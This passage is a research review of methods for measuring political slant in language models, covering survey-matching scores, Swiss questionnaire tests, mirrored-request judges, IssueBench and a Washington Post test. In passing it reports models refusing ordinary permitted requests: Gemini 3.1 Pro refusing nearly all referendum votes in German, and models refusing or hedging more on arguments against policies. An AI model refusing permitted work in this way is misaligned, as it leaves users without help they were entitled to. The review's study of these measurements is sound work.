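For ordered options, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the differences between the running totals, which is 0.40 here. The alignment score is 1 − 0.40/3, or about 0.87.

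For the same group, a model that guesses at random, giving each option a probability of 0.25, scores 0.78. A model that always answers "a great deal", the group's most common answer, scores only 0.72. Random guessing scores well whenever a group's answers are spread out, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the model shares the group's opinions.

A model can appear to match a group simply because both give evenly spread answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models a US Census Bureau survey and found that many answers depended on the position or letter of an option. Once they randomised the order, the models' answers were close to uniform, and the models seemed to represent best whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found a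 similar case when they asked OLMo-3.1-32B to estimate percentages for questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion study, without naming any country. Mongolia, where people's answers are nearly uniform, ranked second of 66 countries and regions in alignment with the model, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text.

The score also doesn't show which party a model leans toward, so researchers have to compare the model's match with one party against its match with the other. The table gives this comparison for four of the OpenAI models. Ada and davinci are base models, which OpenAI trained only to continue text. It trained the other two further on human feedback. The last column comes from a check in which Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answer options.

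| Model | Match with Republicans | Match with Democrats | Closer to | Closer to, options shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.805 | 0.804 | Republicans by 0.001 | Republicans by 0.010 |
| davinci | 0.769 | 0.781 | Democrats by 0.012 | Republicans by 0.003 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.742 | 0.762 | Democrats by 0.020 | Democrats by 0.044 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.679 | 0.718 | Democrats by 0.039 | Democrats by 0.047 |

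Ada, the smallest of the nine models, matched both parties' answers more closely than any other model, as we would expect if near-random answers score well. Davinci's small Democratic lean disappeared when the order of the options changed, so it is not worth interpreting. The lean of the two feedback-trained models increased. Text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 0.99, so uniform guessing does not explain its results well.

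A difference of 0.039 amounts to about 0.12 of a step between neighbouring answers on a four-option question. This is an average over all 1,498 questions, many of which are not obviously partisan, such as whether people worry about losing their job or find organic fruit healthier. Questions on which the parties barely differ lower the average, so it understates the lean on questions that divide them. The lean also varied by subject. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to liberals overall but closer to conservatives on religion.

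*Mind the Gap* (2026) applies the score to public opinion in Asia. Törnberg and Schimmel used Santurkar and colleagues' criteria to choose the panel questions for their experiment with cues about the asker.

### How far added context closed the gap

Santurkar and colleagues next tried to bring the models' answers closer to those of 22 of the groups, using 500 contentious questions. For each question, they tried each of their three kinds of context (a survey answer, a biography and a role prompt) and kept the one that gave the best match. This favours the steered scores, because the best of three attempts will sometimes be closer by luck, and the bare prompt was tried only once.

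Even with that advantage, most models moved only modestly closer to the groups, with ada as the exception, and all the differences between groups remained. Context tended to raise a model's match with every group by a similar factor, so the groups it had matched worst usually remained the worst matched. With context, text-davinci-003 scored 0.767 for Democrats and 0.748 for Republicans, while text-davinci-002 came closest to equal treatment with 0.817 and 0.812. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the earlier table, because that table covers all the questions and these cover only contentious ones.

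Part of the remaining gap came from a lack of variety in the model's answers, since a model that always picks a group's majority answer misses everyone who disagrees. Santurkar and colleagues tested this by replacing each political group's answers with its most common answer. Text-davinci-003's answers then looked much like those of liberals and moderates. The model's answers reflected the typical view but not the disagreement within each group. For example, they gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

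These results describe models from 2022 and earlier, but the gap remains in newer ones. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four recent models 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 combinations of language and country. They measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the models' answers in English with no added context and the answers people in each country had given. They then measured it again with a role prompt ("answer as a person from this country") and with a request to predict what such a person would say.

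| Model | Role prompt: gap before and after | Share closed | Prediction: gap before and after | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.344 → 0.313 | 9% | 0.343 → 0.270 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.311 → 0.291 | 6% | 0.312 → 0.293 | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.368 → 0.309 | 16% | 0.366 → 0.291 | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 → 0.297 | 6% | 0.317 → 0.283 | 11% |

Under the role prompt, GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.193 on average but ended up only 0.031 closer to the country's own answers, so much of the movement went in the wrong direction or overshot. However, the percentages understate what context achieved, because each model gave a single answer per question, country and prompt. When 60% of a country says yes and 40% says no, even the best single answer leaves a gap of 0.4. No prompt could have brought these gaps to zero, and the table doesn't show how much of the remainder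 was avoidable. The comparison is also between countries, so it is only indirect evidence about parties.

Three of the four models were better at predicting a group's survey answers than at answering as its members, which suggests that these are different abilities. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 59 economic questions that Pew asked in 2019. It used three pairs of models, each with a base model and a version trained further to act as an assistant. In one task, the model wrote interview answers as a member of a group, and an LLM judge sorted these into Pew's options. In the other, it estimated what percentage of the group chose each option. The base models were better at answering as group members in every comparison, and the assistants were generally better at estimating.

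The interview answers also explain some of the trouble with partisan role prompts. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the differences between six groups, including Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal and the very conservative. Base models shrank these differences to about 70% of their real size, while the assistants roughly doubled them. When a model exaggerates one party more than the other, it creates a false political lean, as in the invented tax example. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that role prompts brought a model's answers closer to those of real groups but made them less varied.

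A model's alignment score can depend on whether it is calculated from the model's probabilities or from percentages the model is asked to give, even if the model's opinions don't change. Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared the two methods on models prompted to answer as a typical member of a country. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.765 with its probabilities and 0.875 with its stated percentages. Its top answer was about equally close to the country's most common answer with both methods, so the higher score came almost entirely from a more realistic spread of answers. On average across three models, the two methods gave different top answers on 37% of questions.

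Liu, Kaneko and Chu propose a weighted blend of the model's stated percentages and its answer probabilities. The blend agreed with the model's most likely answer 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for stated percentages alone, but was slightly further from the human answers. It may be useful for simulating surveys. A model can estimate Republican opinion perfectly and still give every user a Democratic answer, so the probabilities are better for measuring slant because they determine what a user receives.

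### Questionnaire Modeling

When a model gets a forced-choice question without added context, its answer can flip if the wording changes. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with Questionnaire Modeling, which puts a real person's questionnaire answers in the prompt. The data come from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates by giving both the same questionnaire. Haller and colleagues used the 2023 answers of 192 of the 200 members elected to the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament.

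The prompt is a conversation in which a user asks 60 policy questions, on topics such as the retirement age, nuclear power and relations with the EU. The assistant's replies are one politician's real answers, reduced to "yes" or "no". The 61st question is one of seven statements about values, such as "Someone who is not guilty has nothing to fear from state security ...", and the model has to reply yes or no. The prompt doesn't identify the politician or their party, so the model has to infer the politician's outlook from the 60 answers.

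For each politician i, Haller and colleagues read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and rescaled them to add up to one:

p_i = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

They repeated this for every politician and subtracted the share who had really said yes:

bias = average of p_i − share of politicians who answered "yes"

The score is positive when the model overestimates agreement with the statement and negative when it underestimates it. For example, 88.9% of the politicians agreed that digitalisation offers significantly more opportunities than risks. The average probability of "yes" from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, was about 16%, so its bias on that statement was −73.1 percentage points.

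The design depends on averaging over politicians. Sixty answers from a conservative will push the model towards conservative predictions, and sixty from a socialist will push it the other way. Since the parliament contains both in known proportions, a model that responds properly to each should end up with the parliament's average. The reference point is therefore the answers of elected politicians, who Haller and colleagues assume represent Swiss voters better than the full list of candidates would. But politicians probably hold more consistent views than voters do, which would make them easier to predict.

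### Accuracy and bias

Haller and colleagues also measured accuracy, or how often the model's more probable answer was the politician's real one. A model can have low accuracy and still have no bias. In their example, half of the respondents agree with a statement, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.49 for those who agree and 0.51 for those who disagree. Every prediction is wrong, so accuracy is zero, but the average probability of "yes" is 0.50, the same as the real share, so bias is zero too.

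A model can also predict every person's answer correctly and still be biased on average. Suppose half of the respondents answered "yes", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for them and 0.40 for the rest. Its more likely answer is correct for every person, but its average probability of "yes" is 0.675, which is 17.5 points above the actual share of 50%.

The table gives the main results, averaged over the seven statements. Bias is the average size of the score, ignoring its sign. The last three columns show the standard deviation of the bias score, in percentage points, across the 50 ways Haller and colleagues reworded each statement. Always guessing the majority answer would be 61.6% accurate.

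| Model | Accuracy | Bias | Variation, bare prompt | Variation, random answers | Variation, real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 48.8% | 12.8 | – | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64.1% | 28.7 | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Base | 54.5% | 9.2 | – | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 83.9% | 9.4 | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 88.8% | 5.0 | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
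| GPT-3.5 | 65.8% | 30.8 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |

Accuracy and bias are almost as clearly separate in the real models as in the invented ones. Training the 70B model to follow instructions raised its accuracy by 29 points but did not change its average bias. The same kind of training made the 8B model more accurate and more biased. On the state security statement, the 70B Instruct model had a bias of 0.0 even though it was wrong about more than a quarter of the politicians, because its errors cancelled out.

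Among the instruction-trained Llama models, bias fell as size increased. The 8B model's average bias was 28.7 points, but it would be about 21 without digitalisation. Most of the 405B model's remaining bias was on state security, where it underestimated agreement by 19.8 points.

An average that ignores signs cannot show whether a model leans liberal or conservative, so Haller and colleagues marked the liberal and conservative answers to each statement. GPT-3.5 leaned mostly liberal, while the other models showed no consistent direction. GPT-3.5 underestimated support for putting punishment before reintegration by 46 points and overestimated support for stronger environmental protection by 42, but it also overestimated agreement that everyone benefits from a free market by 29. Haller and colleagues warn that the models' scores may not amount to political bias in general. OLMo 7B Base's average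 bias of 50.8 points clearly does not reflect its politics, because the model answered "no" to all 1,222 prompts.

### Why the scores became more stable

Including real answers in the prompt reduced the effect of rewording for every model that could also answer the bare question. The effect fell sharply for Llama 3.1 405B, from 30.1 points to 11.5, and slightly for GPT-3.5, from 25.2 to 21.7. This comparison was not possible for base models because "yes" and "no" were usually not among their ten most likely replies to a bare question. With 60 examples in the prompt, base models did answer yes or no, so researchers can compare a model before and after instruction training.

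To find out why stability improved, Haller and colleagues replaced the politicians' answers with random ones. For the smaller models and GPT-3.5, random answers worked about as well as real ones, so most of the gain came from showing the model what a reply should look like rather than from information about the person. For the two largest Llama models, real answers worked better. With the 405B model, random answers reduced the variation to 19.9 points and real ones reduced it to 11.5.

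Random answers, however, gave different bias scores, sometimes with the opposite sign, as for Llama 3.1 405B on the free market. A stable score can therefore still depend heavily on the answers placed before the question. The order of the answers also mattered, and the last one had a particularly strong influence. In the original order, the last answer was to a question about whether Switzerland should return to strict neutrality in foreign policy, so an arbitrary feature of the questionnaire's layout affects the results on crime and childcare.

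The average variation from rewording a statement, 11.5 points, is also large compared with the average bias of 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B, most of the variation came from two statements, on digitalisation (38.4) and state security (26.1). It was between 1.3 and 5.3 points on the other five. The small biases on those five are reasonably reliable, but the model's largest bias, on state security, is no bigger than the variation from rewording that statement.

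### Prediction skill and the lean a user meets

A model that predicted every politician's answers perfectly and with full confidence would have a bias of zero on every statement, because its average would equal the parliament's. Its answers to users who gave no context would not affect that score. For example, a model could tell all those users that the environment should come before growth, and Questionnaire Modeling would still rate it unbiased if it correctly predicted from 60 answers which politicians disagree.

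The results fit this concern. Across 56 combinations of model and statement, accuracy and the size of the bias correlated at −0.63, so the better predictors tended to look less biased. The drop in measured bias from 28.7 points for the smallest Llama model to 5.0 for the largest may mostly reflect better use of context. Haller and colleagues accept that a large model with a low score may still be biased without context. They defend their definition by arguing that a model that sticks to one side of an issue, whatever the context, is more biased than one that adapts. That is sensible to measure, but it concerns a model that has already received a lot of political information about someone.

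Training experiments show that a model can get much better at adapting to context while its default answers barely change. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), researchers trained a model on one group's answers to political survey questions until its default answers took that group's side 93% of the time. The model then adapted poorly when the prompt described a different group, scoring 31% for adapting to context. Further training in recognising which answer belongs to which group raised this score to 66%, but the default answers still took the first group's side 90% of the time, so a user who asked a question without context would have noticed little change.

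In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) put the same 67 Smartvote questions to 66 models without giving them sample answers, and compared their answers with those of 184 of the elected politicians. All the models clustered to the left of the parliament's centre. This does not contradict the Llama scores, which measure how well a model predicts other people's answers rather than what it answers itself. The comparison between the two studies is also not controlled, because Barmettler asked in German, mostly used other models, kept the four-point answer scale and included Smartvote's arguments for and against each proposal. Still, a consistent left lean in the models' own answers is what we would expect if the objection is right, and the Llama scores alone would not have shown it.

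Comparisons with human answers still depend on which questions are asked. Barmettler also gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time when asked in German, so the analysis covers the other eight. These had generally agreed most with the left-wing parties on Smartvote, but on the referendums five of them agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict which side it took on the referendums. Part of the shift may come from caution about change, which left-wing parties recommend more often. Grok voted yes on only 6% of the proposals and Mistral on 17%, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. But the other six models voted yes about half the time, so caution cannot explain the whole shift.

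Another possible explanation is that the models remember referendum results they have read. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 97.9% of the time. Barmettler argues that remembering results would not determine which party a model agrees with. But a model that recalled the winners would agree most with the parties that win most often, and in a country governed by broad coalitions those may well be the centrist ones. Agreement with the voters did not fall significantly on referendums held after a model's release, which counts against this explanation, but no model had more than eight such votes.

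## Scoring slant in free-text answers

Survey comparisons need answers that fit a list of options, but chatbots usually answer political questions in paragraphs. To score an essay on immigration, someone has to decide how far it leans and from what starting point. An essay can also cover both sides and still describe one of them with contempt. In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed scoring both what a model writes about an issue and how it writes it. They applied the method to eleven open-source models and examined each issue separately, so that a lean on one would not cancel out a lean on another.

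### The model's own writing as a ruler

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) extended that list of topics and built its scale from the model's own writing. Each model wrote the case for a policy, the case against it and some neutral text, and the slant score was where the neutral text fell between the two cases. The study covered 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. Each of the 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic has 10 passages for, 10 against and 10 neutral, or about 74,000 passages in all.

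Each prompt combined one of five sentence frames, one of five aspects of the topic and one of five stance words for its side, as in "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies." The opposing version replaces "supporting" with a word such as "opposing", and the neutral version uses a word such as "regarding". These parts make 125 possible prompts for each side. A program drew 10 for each side, so the 30 passages in a cell came from 30 different prompts.

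To score the passages, they first used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A simple classifier then learned to tell the 10 passages for from the 10 against. For each neutral passage, it estimated the probability p that the passage belonged with the case for, which gives a score of

s = 2p − 1

A passage with a p of 0.7 scores +0.4, and one with a p of 0.2 scores −0.6. Amayuelas and colleagues repeated this scoring with three embedding models, put the scores on a common scale and averaged them. A cell's neutral point is the average score of its 10 neutral passages. Each cell has its own classifier, so the method never scores a Thai passage on a scale built from English ones.

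They then calculated how much of the variation between neutral passages came from each source. Variation between cells is the systematic part.

| Source of variation | Share of all variance | Share of systematic variance |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts within a cell | 88.0% | – |
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4% | 12% |

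Language accounts for about five times as much of the systematic variance as the model does. Almost all of the effect of language depends on the topic, so a single fixed correction for each language would not remove the differences. On democracy, neutral passages in Arabic were the closest to the case for it and those in Japanese were the closest to the case against it, but on AI regulation, the Japanese passages were the closest to the case for regulation.

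The models also shared much of the pattern, and the average of any ten predicted the eleventh's results with a mean correlation of 0.61. However, all of them received the same translated phrases, which Claude Opus 4.7 had produced once for each language, so an odd translation would have shifted every model together. Amayuelas and colleagues estimated this risk by comparing near-synonyms within a language, such as "about" and "regarding". Changing the word moved the neutral point by 0.163, about twice as much as changing the model (0.085) but less than changing the language (0.284). A different translation would therefore need a much larger effect than a synonym to explain the language result.

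Amayuelas and colleagues attribute the 88% of variance within cells to the wording of the prompts. They reran five models at temperature zero, and the share hardly changed (86.8%, against 87.3% before), which rules out random sampling of words as the cause. It doesn't rule out scoring errors, because a classifier trained on 20 passages will misplace some texts at any temperature. On argued passages held out of its training, the classifier ranked a passage arguing for a position above one arguing against it only 79% of the time. Effects that a prompt had on all the models alike account for at most 45% of the variance within cells. The rest could be models reacting differently to the same words, or measurement error.

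A single passage is very weak evidence of a model's usual slant. Amayuelas and colleagues estimated the reliability of ten-passage averages at 0.93 when they pooled all the models, but at only 0.40 for one model in one language on one topic.

### Why the ruler cannot show left or right

Three people checked the classifier's scores by rating neutral passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian from −2 (clearly opposes the policy) to +2 (clearly supports it), without seeing the scores. On individual passages, the correlation between the classifier's scores and the human ratings was 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between the two people who rated the English passages. Averaging by topic raised the classifier's correlation with the ratings to between 0.51 and 0.77. This is fair support for using the averages to compare topics within one language. However, the main finding compares the same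 topic across languages, and Amayuelas and colleagues report no human test of that comparison.

The researchers do not claim that the scores measure left or right. The prompts argue for or against phrases such as "security measures", "migration flows" and "online content", none of which is tied to a party. If the researchers swapped the labels "for" and "against" on a topic, every score would change sign and the variance shares would stay the same. They also rescaled each set of scores around its own average, so a final score of zero means the average for that set, not the midpoint between the cases for and against.

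Measuring a model's neutral text against its own cases for and against a policy can also hide a slant. Suppose an outside reader could score any text from −10 (wholly against the policy) to +10 (wholly for it). The model's case for the policy scores +8, but its case against is full of concessions and scores only −2. Its neutral text scores +3, exactly halfway between the two cases, so the method finds no slant, although the reader sees a text that favours the policy. Motoki and colleagues' comparison of default answers with partisan portraits had the same weakness. A model that slants everything it writes also shifts the cases it is measured against, so the model's 12% share does not mean that all models have similar politics. To find this kind of slant, researchers have to compare the two cases with each other.

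### Mirrored requests

In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a test of whether an assistant treats both sides of an issue alike. A judge model reads two conversations in which users ask for the same kind of help on opposite sides. In the grading instructions that Amayuelas and colleagues adapted from the test, the judge reports whether the assistant gave more help to the supporting side, more help to the opposing side, or the same response to both. Declining both requests counts as equal treatment.

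The judge must also consider quality. For arguments, the criteria are evidence and persuasiveness. Only evidence for the requested position counts, so a model gets no credit for rebutting that position. For explanations, the criteria are comprehensiveness, clarity and accuracy. For creative writing, they are originality, execution and whether the piece holds the reader's attention. Two separate scales from 1 to 5 record how far each response complied and how much it hedged.

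On Anthropic's own test, GPT-5 was even-handed in 89% of cases and Llama 4 in 66%, according to eWeek's article *Anthropic*. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often (46%), ahead of Grok 4 (34%), Llama 4 (31%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (28%). Refusals ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. A model could acknowledge opposing views often and still be slanted, if it added counterarguments only to essays for one side.

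Amayuelas and colleagues applied their version to 12,318 pairs of argued passages. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, graded 14.5% of the pairs as uneven. The supporting side got more help in 13.4% of pairs and the opposing side in 1.2%, and all 11 models helped the supporting side more often. On gender, immigration and climate change, between 60% and 75% of pairs were even, compared with more than 82% on every other topic. The share of even pairs ranged from 69.2% for Aya Expanse 32B to 99.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, which was grading its own answers.

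Two other measurements point in the same direction. Cases against a policy contained more hedging, by 0.43 points on the five-point scale, and models refused to write them 2.86 times as often as cases in favor. Refusals were rare, though: they made up about 1% of all passages, and three models produced 84% of the refusals.

Some of the imbalance probably comes from paired requests that were not true opposites. Two of the five sentence frames attach the stance word to the topic instead of the policy, so they can produce "Prepare a report opposing gender equality, considering workplace issues", and even a request for a report "supporting climate change". Many people who object to particular gender policies would not say they oppose gender equality, so a model that hesitates over the first request may be reacting to a more extreme position than the one in the request supporting gender equality.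 But the wording is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the models also treated the two sides unevenly on immigration, where opposition is a common political view.

### Rubrics for single answers

A mirrored comparison can miss a model that treats both sides equally badly, for example by amplifying each user's prejudice. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that penalises this directly. It uses about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. For the US border, the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control", while the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests.

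GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as its own
- covering only one side when the user did not ask for that
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero, so the scores are useful for comparing models but don't measure how far a model is from perfect objectivity. They also combine different kinds of faults, so they don't show whether a model leans left or right.

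Bias was low on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected the models more than charged conservative ones did. This could mean that the models are more easily drawn to the left, but the two charged questions on a topic are not exact mirror images, and OpenAI may have made the liberal ones more provocative.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. That total covers responses on every subject, including recipes and code. If one response in a hundred were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI does not report what share of responses are about politics, so the estimate is of little use for judging the risk to someone who asks about politics.

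### Stance labels

Stance labels are a simpler way to score a text. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combines 212 political issues with 3,916 templates for writing tasks, such as "write a blog about", all extracted from 1.77 million opening messages in real chatbot conversations. Each issue has three wordings, for instance "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". In the experiments, eight models answered 1,000 of the templates for every issue and wording, five times each. A judge model then labelled each text as only for, mostly for, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against, or a refusal.

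With the neutral wording, at least half of each model's texts had the same label on 70% or more of the issues. This was true of GPT-4o mini on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those it took a side. Some of these stances are what most people would want, since 25 of the issues are crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. Other stances are contested, such as GPT-4o mini's almost entirely positive texts about gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions.

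These default stances also affected how well the model followed instructions. The more often GPT-4o mini wrote purely positive texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote purely negative ones when told to (correlation −0.65). A model's default lean can therefore lead it to follow requests to argue one side more reliably than requests to argue the other.

A label of "for" doesn't show which party a text agrees with, so Röttger and colleagues compared the texts with votes by Democratic and Republican visitors to iSideWith, a political quiz website, on 20 of the issues. They subtracted the share against from the share in favour, both for each party's voters and for the models' texts, which gives a score between −1 and +1. The models were closer to the Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. The average gap was about 0.3 to Democrats and 0.8 to Republicans. The published version of *IssueBench*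 (2026) reports the same direction of slant for ten models.

The difference is large, but 20 issues may not represent American politics, and the voters are volunteers, not a random sample like Pew's. The scale also gives a model about the same score whether it writes only balanced texts or writes half its texts for a position and half against. On the death penalty, a model that did either would score close to Democrats, who were almost evenly split, at −0.04.

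### The Swedish election study

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted IssueBench to Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from popular Swedish voting guides, with 77 writing tasks and three wordings. Six models answered every prompt in Swedish, producing 148,302 responses. For each model, the table counts the proposals on which at least half of the responses to the neutral wording had the same label.

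| Model | Only for | Mostly for | Neutral | Against | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 0 | 31 | 0 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 0 | 43 | 0 | 37 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 54 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 5 | 77 | 0 | 23 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 48 |

No model wrote mostly against any proposal, even though the list included leaving the EU, leaving NATO and allowing nuclear weapons on Swedish territory. The likely cause is the supposedly neutral wording of the prompts. One prompt, "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", asks for a case in favour, which makes it a directed request in Goldfarb and colleagues' scheme. Some of GPT's 77 neutral results may therefore be failures to do what the user asked.

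Comparisons between the models are more informative, because all six received the same prompts. Bruinsma and colleagues scored the labels from +2 (only for) to −2 (only against) and averaged them, leaving out refusals. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts only for, 1 mostly for, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against:

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, Grok scored +1.92 and the others averaged +0.79. These two proposals point in opposite political directions, and the other models on average wrote in favour of both, as one would expect if the prompts were leading them. Grok's answers were more conservative than theirs on both. Grok was also more supportive than the others of deporting people for minor offences, banning the burqa in public and life sentences for teenagers.

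To compare the models with parties, Bruinsma and colleagues took the parties' answers to 97 of the proposals, coded as −2, −1, +1 or +2, and calculated their average distance from each model's scores. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, with average distances between 1.45 and 1.52. But Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the main centre-right party, and no difference between parties was statistically significant for any model.

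The Chalmers University of Technology press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as a finding that most of the models are centrist. The distances are weak evidence for that. A model that wrote balanced text on every proposal would score 0 on each one, and its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's answers, between 1 and 2. It would appear closest to whichever party gave the mildest answers. All the distances in the study fall between 1.45 and 1.92, so they may reflect how strongly the parties answered as much as where the models stand. Random guessing caused a similar problem for Santurkar and colleagues' alignment score.

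The study by Bruinsma and colleagues also complicates the finding by Amayuelas and colleagues that models give less help with arguing against a policy than for it. The models argued against a proposal in 97% to 99% of texts when told to write that it was a bad idea, and in favour in 83% to 93% when the prompt called it a good idea. The two studies measured different things, since an essay can oppose a policy and still hedge more than the essay supporting it. But the Swedish results make it unlikely that models are generally reluctant to argue against policies. The imbalance that Amayuelas and colleagues found probably depends on which policies the prompts named.

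### The Washington Post test

The *Washington Post* published a test in June 2026 whose results look much more one-sided. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes how the newspaper asked six models more than two dozen political questions. The questions came from an earlier study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, who had asked members of the public to rate the slant of models' answers. The system prompt included the instructions "Write no more than 30 words. Write at the 9th grade level." A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the percentages.

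| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave a purely right-leaning answer only once. The model favoured abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and single-payer healthcare. Arya comes from Gab, a right-wing social network that advertises the model's conservative principles, but Arya's answers were 12 times as likely to contain a left-leaning argument as a right-leaning one. Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Schaul had each model answer every question five times, and the proportions remained fairly stable.

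The main objection is that few users ask for a political answer in 30 words of simple language. A model that would normally write three balanced paragraphs may have to pick one side to fit the limit. Anthropic told the *Post* that the test did not reflect how most people use its products and that Claude usually has more space for context. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the findings, and Google could not reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. The Dartmouth and Stanford researchers had used the same system prompt but allowed longer answers.

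The Swedish study suggests that format matters a great deal. When answers could run to several hundred words, OpenAI's model was the most balanced of the six in that study, whereas GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided in the *Post* test. The language, the questions and probably the model version also differed, so length may not be the only cause. Either way, the 80% does not measure how often ordinary ChatGPT answers are one-sided.

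The word limit does not fully explain the one-sided answers, because thirty words are enough for two sides, as this 27-word example shows: "Supporters say higher taxes on the wealthy would fund services and reduce inequality. Opponents say they discourage investment and that high earners already pay most income tax." Gemini gave similar answers on nearly every question. The limit was also the same for both sides, so a model without a lean would drop the left-leaning argument about as often as the right-leaning one. GPT-5.5 almost always dropped the right-leaning one, which is good evidence of a lean on these questions, even if longer answers would often hide it.

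The choice of questions weakens that evidence somewhat. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Gemini counted as balanced because it was the only model to offer an argument for conquest. Models that only opposed conquest counted as left-leaning, though most conservatives would presumably oppose it too. The Decoder adds that on some topics the position counted as right-leaning conflicts with scientific consensus. With so few questions, each one changes a model's score by three or four percentage points. A handful of badly chosen questions would therefore matter, but they could not account for most of GPT-5.5's 80%.

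The scoring can also miss slant. An answer that mentions both positions and then recommends the left-leaning one still counts as presenting both, so Gemini's 93% doesn't mean that it gave the two sides equal weight.

### How far to trust a model as judge

The *Post*'s main results come from a human reader, but reading 148,000 texts by hand is impractical. Most large studies use an LLM judge instead, and some checked it more carefully than others.

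| Study | Judge | What the judge decides | Check on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Stance of a text | 500 texts labelled by researchers |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Stance of a text | 540 texts set aside for human coding, not yet complete |
| Schaul, repeat runs | gpt-oss-20b | Left, right or both | 98% agreement with the reporter |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 thinking | Five kinds of fault | OpenAI's own reference answers, with no agreement rate given |
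| Amayuelas and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Even-handedness of a pair | Two other judges, and 12 disputed pairs read by researchers |

Judges do best when the task is narrow. Röttger and colleagues' judge had an F1 score of 0.77, where F1 measures accuracy across all the labels and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.88 when they merged "only" with "mostly". The judge almost never confused a text in favour with one against, so its errors were mainly about how strongly a text leaned.

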